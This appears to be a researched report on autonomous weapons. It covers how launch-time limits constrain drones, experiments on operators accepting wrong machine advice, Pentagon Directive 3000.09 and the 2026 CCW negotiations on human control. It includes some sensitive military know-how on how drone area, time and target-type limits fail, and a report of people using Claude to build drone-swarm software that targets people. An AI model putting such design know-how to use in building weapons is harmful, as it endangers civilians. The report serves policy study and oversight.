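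Ramos opens with a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

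This example is awkward for someone who wants people to make the decisions. Ramos had experience, context, good soldiers and several sources of information, and he still made the wrong decision. A better commander would probably have done the same, because every report supported it. Ramos lacked information that contradicted the reports, such as a reliable position for every friendly soldier. He concedes that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

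The example doesn't favour an autonomous weapon either. A drone that attacked everyone it saw on that ridge would have attacked the Rangers too, unless it could recognise them as friendly. The case supports Ramos's recommendation that software should inform a person, who then decides. It doesn't test his main claim, that software will fail to work out what people intend, because his mistake was about where the enemy was.

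The 2009 case does show two ways a person in charge can help after something has gone wrong. Somebody reached Ramos by radio within moments, so he had the chance to stop any further shooting. He could also explain the decision and answer for it. Nobody could have contacted the drones near Bakhmut to stop them, and the soldiers using them could not have said afterwards why the drones had picked one target over another.

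Ramos's evidence does not fully support his claim that software cannot replace human judgement at all. To test the claim, researchers would have to show soldiers and software the same street scenes and count the mistakes each made. Lee's remark about frequent errors suggests that software would do badly for now, but it does not show that the problem is permanent. Drones like those near Bakhmut can't provide data for this comparison because they return no pictures of what they attack.

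His argument also matters more in places like Zaporizhzhia, where civilians were everywhere. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, a drone has fewer innocent people to confuse with soldiers. Even there, some soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. The laws of war forbid attacking them, but a drone that kills everything it sees would attack them anyway.

### Limits that people set before launch

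Once nobody can intervene, safety depends on decisions that people made in advance. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that after an enemy jams a drone, only what operators entered before launch still controls what it does. These decisions can set five main kinds of limit.

- *Area.* The drone may attack only inside a boundary, much as a fixed firing sector restricts a gun.
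- *Time.* The drone may search only for a set number of minutes.
- *Target type.* The software may attack only certain classes of object, such as tanks.
- *Self-destruction.* If the drone finds nothing or leaves its area, it destroys itself or makes its charge safe.
- *Knowledge of the ground.* The soldier who launches the drone checks beforehand who and what is in the area.

Suppose soldiers send a drone to look for military trucks in a square one kilometre across. Like the drones near Bakhmut, it takes ten minutes to get there, and it may then search for five minutes. Its software recognises trucks but can't tell military ones from civilian ones. A reconnaissance flight just before launch shows no civilians in the square.

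Now suppose that wind pushes the drone over a village outside the square. If the drone has an accurate position, the area limit works and the drone does not attack. But with satellite navigation jammed, the position comes from comparing the camera's picture with stored photographs, and a bad match could place the drone inside the square when it is really over the village. The area limit would then fail along with the navigation. The time limit still works, because a clock doesn't depend on position. The drones near Bakhmut covered three to five kilometres in ten minutes, or about 24 kilometres an hour on average, so the drone could travel at most about two kilometres before its time ran out:

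*24 km per hour × 5/60 hour = 2 km*

In the other case, the drone stays inside the square, and a farmer drives a truck into it. The drone can attack the truck without breaking any of its limits, because the truck is a permitted type of target in the permitted area at the permitted time. The soldier's check does not help, because it is up to 15 minutes old by the end of the search. Driving at 40 kilometres an hour, the farmer could have been ten kilometres away when the drone took off.

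| Limit | Drone drifts out of the area | Civilian truck drives into the area |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Prevents an attack if the drone's position is accurate | No protection |
| Time | Ends the search within five minutes | Makes an encounter less likely |
| Target type | Protects houses and people, but not the village's trucks | No protection |
| Self-destruction | Ends the flight, if it works | Comes too late |
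| Knowledge of the ground | Does not cover the village | Out of date |

A pilot watching the picture might have noticed crates of vegetables in the back of the truck and turned away, as the American officer over Serbia did when he saw the church. A limit can't do that. It can only make the encounter rarer. If civilian trucks enter the square at random, on average once an hour, the chance that at least one arrives during the search is:

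*1 − e^(−trucks per hour × hours of searching)*

The chance is about 8% for a five-minute search. Cutting the search to one minute would reduce it to under 2%, but the drone would also find fewer military trucks. On a road with 20 civilian trucks an hour, the chance for a five-minute search is about 81%. The soldier's choice of area therefore matters more than any other setting, and choosing well requires knowing how people use the road, which a single reconnaissance flight may not reveal.

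Limiting a drone to certain types of target protects civilians best when civilians don't own anything similar. Few civilians drive tanks, but many drive trucks, and a drone that targets people could target any civilian. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Russian freelancers had used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Its target types included "person", and it could order a detonation without an operator. Its image classifier sorted targets into "friendly" and "enemy", according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), so it had no label meant for civilians.

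An opponent can also interfere with a drone's target recognition. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones. This may save a tank, but the drone might attack something else nearby. Nobody outside the Russian programme knows what a drone does when it cannot find its target.

Self-destruction has its own weaknesses. Some of the AI-equipped drones in the July attack failed to explode, and a faulty detonator could also disable a self-destruct mechanism. A drone that does self-destruct may do so above a street, so disarming the charge is better over a city, although someone then has to deal with the wreckage.

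The Zaporizhzhia drone came down close to the location its operators had programmed, while heading for an object of roughly the kind its makers had trained it to attack. Tighter limits on time or target type would probably not have saved the three people who died. A limit on the area would have saved them if it had excluded the city.

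## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

When a weapon has an operator, accidents reveal little about how often the operator catches its mistakes, because nobody counts the bad shots the operator refused. In an experiment, researchers decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can count both the mistakes people catch and the correct advice they reject.

People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, for example if a crew overlooked a real missile because the software had not flagged it. An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong warning or recommendation, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado.

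### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in an experiment on errors of commission. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary.

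After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. In fact, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

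Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or under, had some university education, and had done the same task in 2022. For the main comparison they used only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for a careful person to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, their statistical model predicted that a cadet would follow it 8.3% of the time and a member of the public 18.2% of the time. They also give figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

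The difference is encouraging, but it may not come from military training. Cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, so they were better at the task before receiving any advice. Chatbots also became common in the three years between the two surveys. The public sample came from nine countries, and West Point selects its students. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. However, none of those factors individually had a detectable effect, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The researchers, one of whom works at West Point, suggest that the academy's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions explains it.

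Stubbornness does not seem to explain the cadets' results. They did change their answers about half as often as the public, whoever the adviser was. But if they were simply stubborn, they would also have rejected good advice more often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues report almost the same rate of *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of a machine's good advice, in both groups, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

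These two figures are hard to interpret, though. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at AI advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that they counted more than that:

*236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 44% with AI advice ≈ 519*

They report 516 rounds for the cadets, so they seem to have included nearly every round with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, received matching advice from the AI and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. They also warn that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about following wrong advice than about rejecting correct advice.

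The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. In this experiment the extensively tested adviser was right no more often than the other, though the cadets could not have known that. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' trust as well placed, and going by test results is sensible when the tests are good. But a crew with the same habit would accept software that its army had wrongly certified.

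### Knowledge of AI and skill at the task

The public sample came from a larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They also measured each person's background in AI from quiz answers, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience with programming and using AI products.

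People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too readily, and experts know its limits.

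The results at best suggest that a short introduction to AI could make soldiers more likely to follow it, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed and did not teach anyone about AI. The top of the curve also depends on few people. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below roughly 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

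Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. The average participant classified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. They were better at telling when to change their answers, which a lower rate of switching does not show by itself.

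People who were better at the task also relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, against 18% for those who got them all right. This does not show that training reduces reliance, because everyone did the same five practice rounds. Testing that would have required giving extra practice to people chosen at random. Still, it makes sense that people who can recognise an aircraft themselves need the adviser less. Even the best performers changed their answers about 24% of the time when the advice came from a human analyst whom the instructions described as well tested.

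### Faults that the machine does not report

The aircraft task could not produce errors of omission, because the adviser always gave advice before anyone could change an answer. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the classic test of both kinds of error. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The other half had only the instruments.

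The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that it did not point out, and followed some of its recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them. The instruments were always correct, so the students could have caught the aid's mistakes by checking them. According to Aviation Today, the response rate of the students with the aid did not come close to that of the students who relied on the instruments alone.

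*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a related experiment that compared how people handled the same events with and without an aid, which helps show whether they would have missed those events anyway. It attributes the errors of omission to having the aid, not to general carelessness. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. A machine can therefore improve a crew's average performance while making the crew worse at dealing with the machine's rare failures, and average scores in an exercise would hide that decline.

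Wrong advice seems to be more harmful than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people use an aid that worked correctly many times before its first failure. Accuracy fell much more when the aid gave wrong advice than when it gave none. This is probably because people who get no advice know they have to do the task themselves, if they notice it at all. An operator who sees a blank label on a track can tell that the computer has not identified it, but a false label of "missile" gives no such warning.

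### Life-and-death choices and chatbots

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated drone strikes to test whether people are more careful when they think lives depend on the answer. Participants briefly saw eight photographs of targets marked as friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to attack individual targets. A robot gave a randomly chosen second opinion, after which participants could change their decision.

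The researchers first showed the participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage left by a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Interviews afterwards suggested that they did. Although the participants knew that the AI could be wrong, two-thirds let it influence their decisions, according to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*. In one of the two experiments, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

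According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, the participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices only about 50%. This fall is larger than the two-thirds figure would suggest. If random advice is right half the time, then:

*final accuracy = 70% − (20 percentage points × share of advice followed)*

If two-thirds of the participants had followed all the advice and the rest had followed none, accuracy would have fallen to about 57%. It would have fallen to 50% only if everyone had always followed the advice. The two press accounts may have rounded the figures or counted different rounds. Either way, participants who wanted to avoid killing civilians abandoned correct answers to follow random advice.

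These participants had a harder task than the cadets because they had to remember photographs they had seen briefly, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. A person with only a hazy memory to go on has little basis for rejecting a second opinion. The participants' position was closer to that of an operator who has to judge a target from a label on a screen than to that of an analyst who can look up recent satellite images.

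Physicians are closer to trained crews than students are, and recent trials have tested them with current AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers inserted serious errors into the chatbot's suggestions for one group but not the other. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot and that those who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse.

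The experiment had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so it can't rule out that the course helped. But 20 hours of instruction did not make the physicians immune to the chatbot's mistakes, even though diagnosis was their profession and using the chatbot was optional.

A later trial tested the effect of changing what physicians see. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated its suggestion. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The researchers tested the two additions together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light is also a less independent check than NORAD's ground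 radars were, because language models learn from similar text and may make the same mistake.

### Whether experts do better

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed several decades of such experiments. They distinguished automation bias from *complacency*, which means checking a machine less than one should. Complacency appears mainly when people must divide their attention between the machine and other tasks. They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, which is discouraging for a navy that relies on crew members to object when the captain is wrong.

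Experience has no consistent effect on whether people catch a machine's mistakes. When software gave radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, their accuracy fell at every level of experience, though the less experienced seemed more inclined to follow the suggestions. One study found that more experienced pilots made more errors of omission. Perhaps years of flying with a reliable system give pilots more reason to stop watching it, but the finding alone does not prove this.

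The West Point results are compatible with the review. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public, but they still followed about one in 12 pieces of wrong advice, even though they could have checked every one. The review's conclusion that the bias "cannot be prevented" is also based only on methods that researchers had tried by 2010. It gives an army good reason to doubt that a lecture or a poster will work, but it does not show that every kind of training fails.

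### Letting trainees see the machine fail

The most promising training method is to let people experience the machine's failures before they depend on it. In a laboratory experiment published in 2008, 24 people operated a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended remedies. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training. They later checked significantly more information before accepting a diagnosis than the others did, though still not always enough. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to check little.

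Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulation with 24 people. During training, alarms failed to sound for some participants, while the others were only told that the system might fail. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the process more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they were as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis without checking it, so they made no fewer errors of commission.

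The improvement was therefore narrow. The trainees had learned that the alarm could fail, but they did not apply this lesson to the diagnosis, although both belonged to the same aid. For a Patriot crew, this suggests that drills in which the computer misses a real missile would do little to prepare soldiers for a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile. They would need separate drills for false labels, and perhaps for false tracks, where nothing is in the air. Each experiment had only 24 people, so a modest effect on errors of commission could also have gone unnoticed.

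In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed, and whether the failure was the first or second they had seen. Failures affected people more than good experiences did. An instructor may therefore need only a few convincing failures to change how a crew behaves. But a crew that has just seen a bad failure may also begin to reject correct warnings.

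These results support practical exercises in which the machine makes the particular errors that the crew will have to catch. The evidence for building skill at the underlying task is weaker, because it comes from comparing people who were already good or bad at it. Warnings and general instruction alone have not prevented automation bias. A course on AI may be a useful start, but the physicians' results show that it is not enough. Hawley reached a similar view from his work with Patriot crews, where he preferred hard cases and expert instructors to rote drills.

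### What it costs to refuse

Operators can catch every false target by refusing to fire at anything, so an army also has to count how many correct engagements they cancel. In an invented example, a weapon system proposes 1,000 engagements, 10 of them aimed at the wrong target, and the operator rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. The operator then stops 6 wrong engagements and cancels about 30 correct ones.

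*wrong engagements stopped: 10 × 0.60 = 6*

*correct engagements cancelled: 990 × 0.03 ≈ 30*

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 4 | 6 |
| Right target | 960 | 30 |

The operator has cut the share of attacks that hit the wrong target from 1% to about 0.4%. But five out of six rejections cancelled a correct attack, because right targets far outnumbered wrong ones. The operator therefore does more good than harm only if a wrong attack is, on average, more than five times as bad as a cancelled correct one.

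In a planned strike on buildings, cancelling 30 targets is usually worthwhile if it spares six buildings full of people who should not have been attacked. An analyst can review the cancelled targets the next day and put most of them back on the list. The army loses some time, and a few targets may move. An army might reasonably accept 100 cancellations for the same result.

In missile defence, cancelling the 30 engagements leaves 30 missiles still coming, and nobody can reconsider the decision the next day. If the six errors were friendly fighters with two people on board each, the operator has saved 12 people and let 30 missiles through. Two missiles killed 37 sailors on the Stark. Another weapon might still stop some of the 30, but the operator could easily cause far more deaths than the software would have alone.

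The result changes if the system makes more mistakes. In Iraq in 2003, two of Patriot's eleven engagements were wrong. With the same rejection rates, an operator would on average have stopped 1.2 of the two wrong ones and cancelled only 0.27 of the nine correct ones. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the operator would be worth having whenever more than about 4.8% of proposals were wrong:

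*wrong share × 0.60 = (1 − wrong share) × 0.03*

The same crew with the same skill could therefore save lives in a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, but cause deaths during a mass missile attack. Commanders would have to decide how readily operators should refuse the machine's proposals as the war changes, and they might not know what share of those proposals were wrong until the war was over.

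They could also tell operators to be more suspicious, but this does not make them better at telling right targets from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, treats suspicion and skill as separate quantities. In this model, each target produces some level of doubt in the operator, and the levels for right and wrong targets form two overlapping bell curves. A more suspicious operator rejects targets at a lower level of doubt. If the operator in the example became suspicious enough to reject 80% of the wrong proposals, with no gain in skill, they would also reject about 10% of the right ones, according to the usual version of the model. They would stop two more errors and cancel about 67 more correct engagements. With greater skill, the curves overlap less, so the operator could stop the same two errors without cancelling any more correct engagements.

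An army that tests its crews only on false targets cannot distinguish these two improvements. It also needs to include real targets and count how many the crews refuse. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case where people rejected correct information from a machine, though the crew may have misread the data more than they distrusted it.

### From a survey to a crew on duty

Some of these findings probably apply in combat. Students, cadets and physicians all accepted wrong advice, in tasks as different as flying a simulator and diagnosing patients. Students missed faults even when correct instruments were in front of them. Soldiers also usually have other tasks competing for their attention, which is when complacency appears.

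The percentages from these experiments do not apply directly to real weapon crews. A Patriot crew knows its equipment far better than a student knows a flight simulator, has colleagues who may object, and can sometimes ask another unit what it sees. It also has orders to follow and a superior who may want a quick answer. A cadet who rejected the AI's advice risked nothing, and earned a small course bonus for completing the survey. The reviews reported from Gaza lasted 20 seconds, compared with the ten seconds the cadets had, but the cadets' pictures contained the evidence needed to find the mistake.

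The experiment was also too short to show much about the attention of a soldier who has watched an almost empty screen for weeks, since half of the cadets finished the whole survey in 12 minutes or less. Crews trained to question the computer may stop doing so after months in which it has been right every day.

The most serious difference may be how often faults occur. The cadets received wrong advice in almost half of their rounds, while a Patriot crew might never see a false missile track in a whole war. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more errors of this kind with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Cadets who had seen 500 correct answers in a row might well have followed a wrong one more than 8.3% of the time.

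Researchers use frequent faults in their experiments because rare ones are expensive to study. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, they have to show people 50,000 proposals to observe 50 wrong ones, which takes 500 shifts if each operator handles 100 per shift. No university could easily pay for this, but an army already runs crews through thousands of shifts in simulators and exercises. It could insert an occasional false track without telling the crews when, along with realistic missiles that they should engage, and record what they do over a year.

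## Rules that require trained and responsible operators

American policy requires realistic tests and trained operators for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't specify what share of mistakes operators must catch. In Geneva, governments have debated for more than a decade whether a treaty should require human control. Supporters of both kinds of rule want someone to be responsible for what a weapon does, which is fair only if that person could have influenced what it did.

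### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

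The more concrete requirements are these:

- *Testing.* The armed services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for behaviour that nobody planned, and test again after later changes.
- *Ending an engagement.* A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
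- *Interface.* A trained operator must be able to understand the controls readily, including which actions are the operator's and which are the weapon's. The display must give clear feedback on the state of the system.
- *Training.* The services must certify that operators have learned the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions.
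- *Procedures.* Each weapon needs established tactics and procedures, including clear steps for switching its functions on and off. Commanders must use it in a way that fits its design, its testing and its operators' training.

Following these requirements might have prevented some accidents. The watch on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF was failing, which clear feedback on the state of the system would have revealed. But the directive had been in force for almost two years when the cruiser fired. Aegis is decades older than the directive, and the Navy can't quickly replace equipment on every ship, so the directive did not ensure that a crew in the Red Sea had what it needed.

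Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must verify that tests have shown that operators can exercise judgement with the actual interface and training. They must also verify that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

The main exemption from this senior review is for operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if their intended targets are objects and not people. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

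Patriot and Phalanx are both exempt. The exemption is reasonable for a gun that has about five seconds to hit a missile, and the requirements on testing, training and interfaces still apply to it. However, the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to attack, and Patriot was meant to be attacking missiles when it killed three airmen in 2003.

### No requirement to approve each attack

The directive describes how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so it does not ban such weapons. It also does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often think it does.

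At the first senior review, Pentagon officials must check that people can exercise judgement in the "envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". An officer could therefore exercise judgement by choosing the area, time limit and type of target before launch. Under this reading, senior officials could approve a drone like those near Bakhmut, with no operator connected, if it passed its tests and met the other requirements.

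The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's principles for AI, which call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles do not specify how fast this must happen, or whether a person, rather than the weapon's own software, has to do it.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that works without an operator, though the Pentagon has not directly denied fielding one. The article also describes weapons that could attack by themselves but that the military treats as semi-autonomous. The Altius drone's maker says it can carry out a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. Commanders may not use such a drone autonomously without the approvals that the directive requires, but a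 unit under heavy attack might be tempted to ignore this legal and administrative barrier.

The directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover software such as Maven, which helped staff prepare the target list that included the school in Minab.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, reviewed the directive soon after its publication. It mainly criticised the Pentagon for not explaining what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. It also objected that the policy does not ban any autonomous weapons outright, even those that attack people, and that officials can waive the senior review.

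Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the policy. In 2019, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The absence of reviews could mean that the Pentagon was not building weapons that needed review, or that it was classifying weapons in ways that avoided it.

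The same official answered several of the criticisms. Human Rights Watch had noticed that "will" had replaced "shall" throughout, which might suggest a weaker obligation. The official said the change only followed the department's style guide, which does tell authors not to use "shall". A more important edit removed a reference to losing "control" of a weapon to unauthorised parties. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement, and called the new text "cleaner". This explanation is less convincing, because American diplomats had also repeatedly objected to "control" in international meetings.

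Defenders of the directive have a better reply on the main point, which is that the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and its surroundings. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately flexible for this reason. Requiring ten minutes of review would be sensible for a strike on a building but would make Phalanx useless, and a rule loose enough for Phalanx would also permit 20-second checks of names on a target list.

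But a flexible standard can still be made specific in each case. The Pentagon could require every approval to record how much time the operator will have, what information the operator will see and who can stop the weapon. Investigators could then compare what happened in an accident with what officials had promised. Without such a record, almost any level of judgement can be called appropriate afterwards.

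### The update ordered in 2026

In 2026, a White House memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The memorandum's wider aim was to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains". That deadline had not passed when Just Security published its article, and the 2023 text was still the policy.

Just Security recommended clarifying the directive's definitions rather than rewriting the whole directive. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft has found. The formation is a "specific target group" that a person selected, so the drones count as semi-autonomous. By the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now search for the tanks one by one.

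If the tanks can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to ten kilometres from where the aircraft saw it:

*search area = π × (10 km)² ≈ 314 square kilometres*

Anything in that area that resembles a tank might then become a target, even though the commander approved an attack on only one formation in one place. The article concludes that it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible if the drones broke the laws of war. A revised directive could settle the first question by requiring the drones to stop attacking when the group disperses. That requirement could also make the drones less useful, since an enemy would learn to scatter.

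The update will matter less if nobody can check whether weapons meet it. The directive gives much of this work to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the tests were realistic. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying it had been doing redundant work. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, so testing did not stop. But fewer people outside the services can now challenge a service that wants to field a weapon quickly. Hawley's team had faced that kind of pressure to approve new Patriot software.

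Changes in operator training, such as the Army's planned merger of two Patriot specialties, are harder to assess. The directive requires certification whether or not the training changes, and a service can certify operators for completing a course without showing that they can catch a false track.

### The elements adopted in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

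From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for 30 days to write "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The last meeting ran so late that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock". The official date of adoption is therefore Friday 4 September 2026, although it was already Saturday in Geneva.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's definition, which covers combinations of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and thereby causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

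Before the adoption, the chair stated an interpretation of this definition for the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition could therefore cover a Patriot battery even when its crew has chosen semi-automatic mode, because the battery could still fire by itself in automatic mode. The definition excludes attacks on a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of target and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the weapon is autonomous. The chair's distinction is close to the American one and leaves the same uncertainty about tanks that scatter.

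The chair later told member states that the elements include a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and a description of how people exercise them. His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that an earlier draft, from November 2024, would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Similar wording was still in the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*.

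How much intervention this requires is debatable. Before the adoption, Türkiye recorded its view that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control". It also said the text allows a weapon to act by itself within mission limits a person has already authorised. On this interpretation, people could satisfy the requirement by setting a drone's area and time limit before launch, even if nobody could call the drone back.

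The chair's summary describes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. It does not mention training by name, but an untrained operator could hardly meet that requirement. The same group had agreed in 2023 that states should give operators appropriate training and instructions, and its mandate required it to build on such earlier conclusions.

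Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the reference to human control but called the report "significantly watered down". States including Russia and the United States had insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and leaves out weapon design and development.

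These deletions matter to operators because someone who can't predict what a weapon normally does will struggle to notice when it does something wrong. Designers also decide what the weapon's display will show before it reaches a crew. The United States asks its own developers for reliable, traceable and explainable AI, so it does not reject these ideas in principle. American diplomats may have been willing to accept such standards as national policy but not as the start of an international obligation, though Human Rights Watch does not say which state asked for which deletion.

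### The November compromise

The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

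After all-night talks, the conference agreed on a weaker mandate early on 21 November. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

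Diplomats blamed Russia most. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, describes Russian delaying tactics from the first day. The American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept but were reluctant to commit to a treaty. The summary is less clear about other military powers, because it lists European and NATO states as supportive of a new protocol or open to one, then names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

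In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. That was many more than supported a treaty in Geneva, perhaps because a state can vote for an "instrument" without promising to be bound by it.

### What governments and campaigners mean by human control

All the main parties say they want people to remain responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about how much a person must be able to do and who decides.

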